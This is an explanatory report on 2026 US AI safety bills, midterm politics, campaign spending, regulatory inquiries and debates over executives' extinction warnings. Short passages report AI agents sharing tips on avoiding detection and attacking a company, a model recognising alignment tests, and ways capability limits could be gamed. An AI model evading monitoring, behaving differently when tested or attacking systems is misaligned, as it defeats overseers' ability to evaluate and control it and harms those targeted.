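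Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had changed the definition since announcing the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, so an AI only as capable as a person would have been illegal. The later version is narrower but still broad, because "most" tasks is a lower bar than "nearly all" and AI systems already outperform most people at many tasks. A court would have to decide which tasks to count.

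The other half of the definition is closer to what people fear but harder to test, because no regulator can safely run a direct test of whether a system could destroy humanity. The bill therefore also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Common Dreams also lists the ability to evade shutdown commands.

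Reports differ on how the bill treats a model with one of these traits. Roll Call says the bill bans such a model, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. A literal ban might make some existing models illegal, because AI agents have already shown some capacity for deception. OpenAI's agents had swapped tips on avoiding detection months earlier.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, which is about half of what researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, could reach that threshold in four months at full speed. So the pause would affect many more companies than the few developing the most advanced systems.

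The bill's pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill sets no end date for the pause, so if Congress refused to fund the department, the pause would continue indefinitely.

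Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a personal statement that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the letter to the Senate a week earlier, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and said a more measured approach was needed.

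Casar acknowledged another objection, that an American pause would achieve little without an international agreement. To address this, the sponsors' bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had promised this from the start, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the domestic pause would begin at once and the agreements might take years, so a Chinese company could still use the time to catch up.

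### Three bills with a better chance

Cappelletti wrote in September that the ban was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted "three serious frontier AI bills": the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. They did not include the ban.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July with four other members from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their safety work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not put his name to the new version, though she says they are still talking.

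Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the beginning of December. In the same week, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
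| Who decides | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests the models | The department sets the rules and reviews models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What triggers action | Training with 10²⁵ operations, or signs of superintelligence | Any use of a frontier model, even inside the company; capabilities growing too fast | A plan to release an advanced model | Evidence that a model is dangerous |
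| What the law would forbid | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development until there are rules | Models that fail government standards; growth beyond limits the regulator sets | Release without approval | Release of a model the government blocks |
| Status in early December | Published in September; not passed | Discussion draft | Introduced; not passed | Revised; not passed |

The timing of government intervention makes a large practical difference. The MONITOR Act requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. But OpenAI was still testing the agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so a check before release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act also requires tests before a company uses a model internally.

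The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. The regulator could order a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would therefore write into law much of what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for in July, although they wanted an international effort and the act would bind only companies under American law.

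The draft would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. This would give companies a financial reason to be careful even where the regulator has written no rule. Liability would do less to deter extinction risks, since nobody would be left to sue, but it could discourage smaller accidents that might come first.

Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Amodei had warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he was right, most of the measures would begin only after agents had gained that ability.

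None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a big change from 2025, when the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. States also continued to act on their own. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up implementation of a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan of his own. Cappelletti connects such proposals with the 2028 presidential election, in which both men might run.

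Anthropic had also been circulating a draft law, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. That would conflict with the view Anthropic's chief executive expressed in June, that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

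Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to rush through a law of their own.

### The midterms

Democrats had won at least 256 of the 435 seats in the House and 55 of the 100 in the Senate in the midterms, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published on 17 November. The law firm called AI a "newly prominent issue" and said candidates of both parties had campaigned on it. It named concerns about jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's safety with chatbots, but not about extinction.

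Few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the most important issue for their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The share voting out of fear of extinction would be even smaller. That question was stricter than the one in The Argument's spring poll, in which 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

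Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably connected to issues that did move votes, such as the economy and a feeling that the government served the rich. This seems plausible, since a voter who worries about losing a job to AI may tell a pollster that the issue is jobs, but that overlap also makes AI's influence almost impossible to measure.

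People could vote directly on data centres, and they approved all but one of 41 local measures to restrict them, as Merchant (2026) describes in *A generative election*. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

Frontier AI companies need data centres to train their models, so enough local bans could slow AI development, even if people vote for them to keep electricity prices down rather than to prevent extinction. The bans could also just push the data centres elsewhere.

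### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large investment firm, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

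AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to figures in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

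Afterwards the networks grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that their makers said would automate jobs "and maybe kill us all".

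The advertisements often did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The groups wanted to influence AI law, but they evidently thought that voters cared more about other issues.

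Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Hashim wrote that the pro-safety groups, by contrast, "won big". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

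These records are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI safety. In such a good year for Democrats, a group's success depended mostly on how many Republicans it had supported, and most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in close races lost. A group could also improve its record by giving money to candidates who were certain to win. Leading the Future's finances are better evidence that it was in trouble. It reported no new donations in the third quarter and finished the election with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had started with. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

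### What the new Congress might do

Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the original FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by refusing to end the debate. With 55 or 56 seats, Democrats would need the support of four or five Republicans. Hashim thinks the Republicans' defeat will make some of them more willing to defy Trump.

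Trump could still veto the law. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 members of the House and 67 senators. By WilmerHale's figures, they would have to win over as many as 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, which is much harder than passing the law. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and may blame advisers who opposed regulation. This is a guess about Trump's mood, and his remarks of 19 November suggest he would not sign.

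Democrats also disagree among themselves. Sanders and Casar want a ban, while Trahan's bill has no binding federal safety standards. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The ballot measures support her claim about voters if "guardrails" includes limits on data centres, but they are weaker evidence of support for her own bill, which concerns the safety of AI models.

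Investigations will probably come before laws, since a majority in either chamber can start one without the president's agreement. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about the government's own testing centre, which began as Biden's AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Casar said before the election that Democrats would summon the heads of AI companies.

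China may take up much of that time. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips that had reached China through another company. He said he had not known about this.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, had begun an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

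The FTC needed no new law for its inquiry, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company says its model is safe while its own tests suggest otherwise, the agency can treat that as deceiving customers. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

Under consumer law, a company that publishes detailed safety promises gives the agency more to check than one that promises nothing, so lawyers may advise companies to say less. WilmerHale told its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Openly admitting that a model might one day escape control is also not deception, however dangerous the model is.

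State officials used similar laws for a more familiar purpose. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children.

### The United Nations, China and Europe

Trump attacked global control of AI at the United Nations while technology executives were asking the organisation to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The United Nations can bring governments together, but it has no way to inspect data centres, and the United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution. An agreement between those two countries would therefore matter far more than action by the United Nations.

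They had an opportunity that week, when China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington. Cappelletti reported that AI safety would be a central part of the talks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders compared the situation with the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

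Trump saw AI development as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the General Assembly, adding that America was far ahead and would stay there. This belief gives him little reason to accept limits, though he might still agree to narrower rules, for instance on biological weapons, where neither side gains by letting the technology spread. At the end of November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was still describing a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development as something they had yet to negotiate.

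The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models were already in force, and the law allowed fines from August 2026. Britain continued to test models rather than limit them. In December its AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

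Governments responded fastest to a more concrete danger. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. America's National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Officials could tell people what to do because newer cryptographic standards already existed, whereas there is no equivalent standard for controlling a superintelligence.

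### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei published the sequel to his essay, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Over the previous year, Brockman had funded a campaign for light regulation.

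The July statement on pacing had lacked an agreed measure of capability. Altman and Brockman now suggested one, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability it gave to the words that actually followed:

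perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 50% and the next 12.5%. The square root of their product is 25%, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score that no company's model could go below until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

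Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Anyone with access to the model can calculate it from an agreed set of texts, and it usually improves as models become more capable. Unlike a limit on computing power, it also reflects better algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the yardstick misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

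The last objection is the most serious for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or running a long project without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more powerful this way, and the agreed measure would show no change. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning in August, when it was worried about what its next model might do.

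A compute limit would catch that extra training but miss better algorithms. An agreement could combine the two measures, so that a company would have to evade both. It could also require direct tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the results would be closer to what people want to know. But direct tests work only if models perform as well as they can, and the British result suggests that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

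## Are the warnings sincere, a sales pitch or a distraction?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have asked for limits on products their own companies sell, and many people suspect their motives. In a Politico poll in September 2026, about a quarter of Americans said AI executives' warnings that AI could kill humanity were marketing. Critics have also accused the companies of wanting rules that would shut out rivals, and of drawing attention away from the harm AI already does.

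### Does fear sell?

A company that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Mandeep Singh told Peck that such warnings might help AI companies' sales.

Specht points out that Amodei published his call for a slower pace shortly before Anthropic's expected share listing, when the company was reportedly courting Nvidia as an anchor investor, whose early promise to buy shares reassures others. Specht thinks a well-timed warning can let a company use its caution as a credential. But Anthropic or its leaders had also issued warnings in January, June and July, so almost any listing date that year would have come soon after one.

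The investor Michael Burry called the talk of slowing down "self-serving", as Scott (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic*. Huang (2026), of the Chinese news service Cailian Press, lists Burry's four reasons:

1. Large language models are not general AI and cannot become it, so there is nothing that needs slowing.
2. Competition is eroding the leaders' advantage, and a slowdown would protect them.
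3. Companies need hype to sell shares, and calling your own product dangerously powerful is a boast.
4. Growth is slowing anyway and listing plans are slipping, so the companies are making a virtue of necessity.

Only Burry's claim about language models bears on whether the danger is real. If he is wrong about that, the companies' warnings could be self-serving and still be right. AI agents attacked real companies in 2026, whether or not those agents count as general AI. Burry also has a financial interest, having disclosed bets against Nvidia and other AI shares.

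Warnings about hacking probably sell AI better than warnings about extinction. When Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, it described an ability that banks and governments might pay for. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is a much worse advertisement, because customers want software that does what they ask.

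Some of the people now giving the warnings first gave them before they had any AI to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Amodei did not yet work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could learn to cooperate on safety. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

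Amodei therefore did not invent the fear for the share sale. But a company can sincerely hold a belief and also notice that it is good for business. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy, proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In November 2026 Brockman joined Altman in calling for limits on AI. He may have changed his mind, or Hedley may be remembering him unfairly.

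People who give up money to issue a warning are more convincing, because someone who was only promoting a product would have no reason to give it up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he risked losing about $2 million in shares. Alexander says Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions too, but that is a guess, and Coxon kept his stake in OpenAI.

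Public statements are much weaker evidence of sincerity than actions that require a sacrifice. According to Specht, Elon Musk dismissed a departing Anthropic researcher's warnings as a "psy op" only days before he wrote that Amodei was right, and he gave up nothing by saying either.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made a sacrifice by interrupting valuable training in August, although each had a security problem that might have forced it to stop anyway. The companies would also lose out if the government took a stake in them, as some investors feared. Shares in OpenAI's backer SoftBank fell sharply on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, which suggests that investors did not read it as a sales pitch.

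Alexander calls the theories of a corporate plot "clearly false". His evidence is strong against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell AI, but weaker against the more modest claim that they are quicker to share their fears when the publicity helps them.

### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs a White House council on science and technology, made this charge after Amodei's essay. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying they should stop pretending they need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested.

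Sacks said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement between competitors.

Sacks wanted to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of an approval process. Europe is already moving that way. Its strict liability rules will cover standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. But liability is a weak deterrent to extinction, and the SAFE AI Act has the same weakness. Sacks also thinks the fears are overblown, and told CBS News for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic".

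In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson explains how safety rules could help large companies. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A yearly audit costing $10 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $100 million. Erickson disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column.

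The argument about audits is sound in general, but the thresholds in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 would usually exempt a smaller company from the main duties. The thresholds could still discourage a growing company from crossing them.

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry. In July Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from such models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to attempts to label Chinese open models as products of stolen technology, and said that American companies such as the coding company Cursor also build on these models. Free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones, but some safety researchers think open models are more dangerous, so a company that cared only about safety might also want to restrict them.

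The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their essays are. OpenAI's record began inconsistently. Altman asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023, but a month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have often been on opposite sides:

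| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in California (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws (2025) | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Amodei opposed the block in the New York Times |
| SB 53 in California (2025) | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Endorsed it |
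| Election campaign of Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act (2026) | Brockman was a major donor to the group that opposed him | Backed the group that supported him |
| Federal law (2026) | Proposed limits that companies would agree among themselves | Asked for a government power to block unsafe models, then circulated a draft that critics called weak |

Most of OpenAI's record looks like ordinary lobbying for lighter rules. It opposed SB 1047, which would have been a good opportunity to support strict regulation if it had wanted to keep out competitors. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, although Google DeepMind's chief executive had signed the Statement on AI Risk and no leader of Meta had. A company's position on extinction risk is evidently a poor guide to how it will lobby.

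Anthropic fits the accusation better because it supported rules that competitors resisted. SB 53 was easy for it to support, since the law mostly requires companies to publish the kind of safety policies that Anthropic already published. But Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals through a strict approval process, because the company proposed making it harder for the government to block a model.

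The draft better supports a different worry, that the companies will write weak rules for themselves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks and Noah both warn of capture, but Sacks fears that the companies will get too much regulation, while Noah fears that they will get too little.

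### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Within days of the pause letter of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models, and they objected to how it used their work. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the choices of people and companies rather than from imaginary digital minds. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws making companies disclose how they train their systems and take responsibility for what those systems produce.

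That June, the editors of the journal Nature agreed. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their appeal to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Lennard (2026) renewed the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept two days after Amodei's essay. She found it suspicious that executives were warning of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She did not claim to know whether the executives believed what they said, but argued that, either way, talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing harms that people already knew about.

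In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also blames journalists. He thinks reporters assume that the people who build AI are the best judges of its dangers, because the industry has drawn on old stories about intelligent machines and an image of its founders as geniuses. Ball notes that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter was too stunned to question it. Ball is right that skill at building language models does not make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But he goes too far in saying that the industry imposed the idea of extinction on others. Alan Turing and I. J. Good raised the danger decades before the industry existed, and Ball himself cites Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who did not run AI companies.

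Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the fear. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, since companies have to worry about any scandal that could damage their brand. The paper finds more merit in the complaint that executives distract people when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

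### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Each person read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

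The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risks:

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
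| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

One result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, three or four should look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. It also did not appear in the larger third experiment, whose figures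 are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points.

People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is odd because human extinction should be worse than biased hiring software. Some may not have taken the question literally.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of such coverage or how editors and legislators divide their time. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already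 documented.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives little support to the charge that warnings of extinction distract people from nearer harms. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Swedish newspapers increased their coverage of short-term risks more than of long-term ones. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to protect children from companion chatbots. Eight weeks after the warnings of September 2026, American voters approved nearly all the local measures to restrict data centres, so if the warnings were meant to distract them from data centres, they failed. None of this shows what journalists and legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

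People who fear extinction may even have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people before Coxon's post, and it is too early to say whether the attention that post drew will last.

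### Motive and truth

Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is correct. Amodei could be right about AI even if he is trying to sell shares, while Coxon could be entirely sincere and still wrong. Ball thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, which would make them sincere but mistaken.

Many sceptics also have money at stake. Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would therefore mean ignoring people on both sides.

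That leaves mainly academics. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them outside companies, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He concludes that independent experts are as concerned as people in the industry. The survey shows that the fear is common outside the companies, but not that the two groups are equally afraid. The question he quotes has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction, so the answers can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate.

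Private documents would be the best evidence of motive. Coxon says executives admit more fear to colleagues than to the press. If their emails show that they admit less, the case that the warnings are marketing becomes much stronger. The Federal Trade Commission has already demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Congress may soon do the same. Investors can also watch whether Anthropic's warnings fade after it sells its shares, or when the warnings begin to drive customers away.

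The SAFE AI Act offers a way to test whether a company's warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture. A company that wanted only an advantage over smaller rivals should resist the bill's liability rules and government evaluators, so support for the bill would be good evidence of sincerity. Opposition would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because a company might have honest objections to the details.

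Researchers could test the charge of distraction by counting the hearings, regulators' staff and research grants devoted to present harms before and after major warnings. They could also check whether companies bring up extinction when they argue against rules on privacy, copyright or children's safety.

Answering these questions fully would not settle how dangerous AI is, because that depends on whether developers can keep control of systems much more capable than today's.
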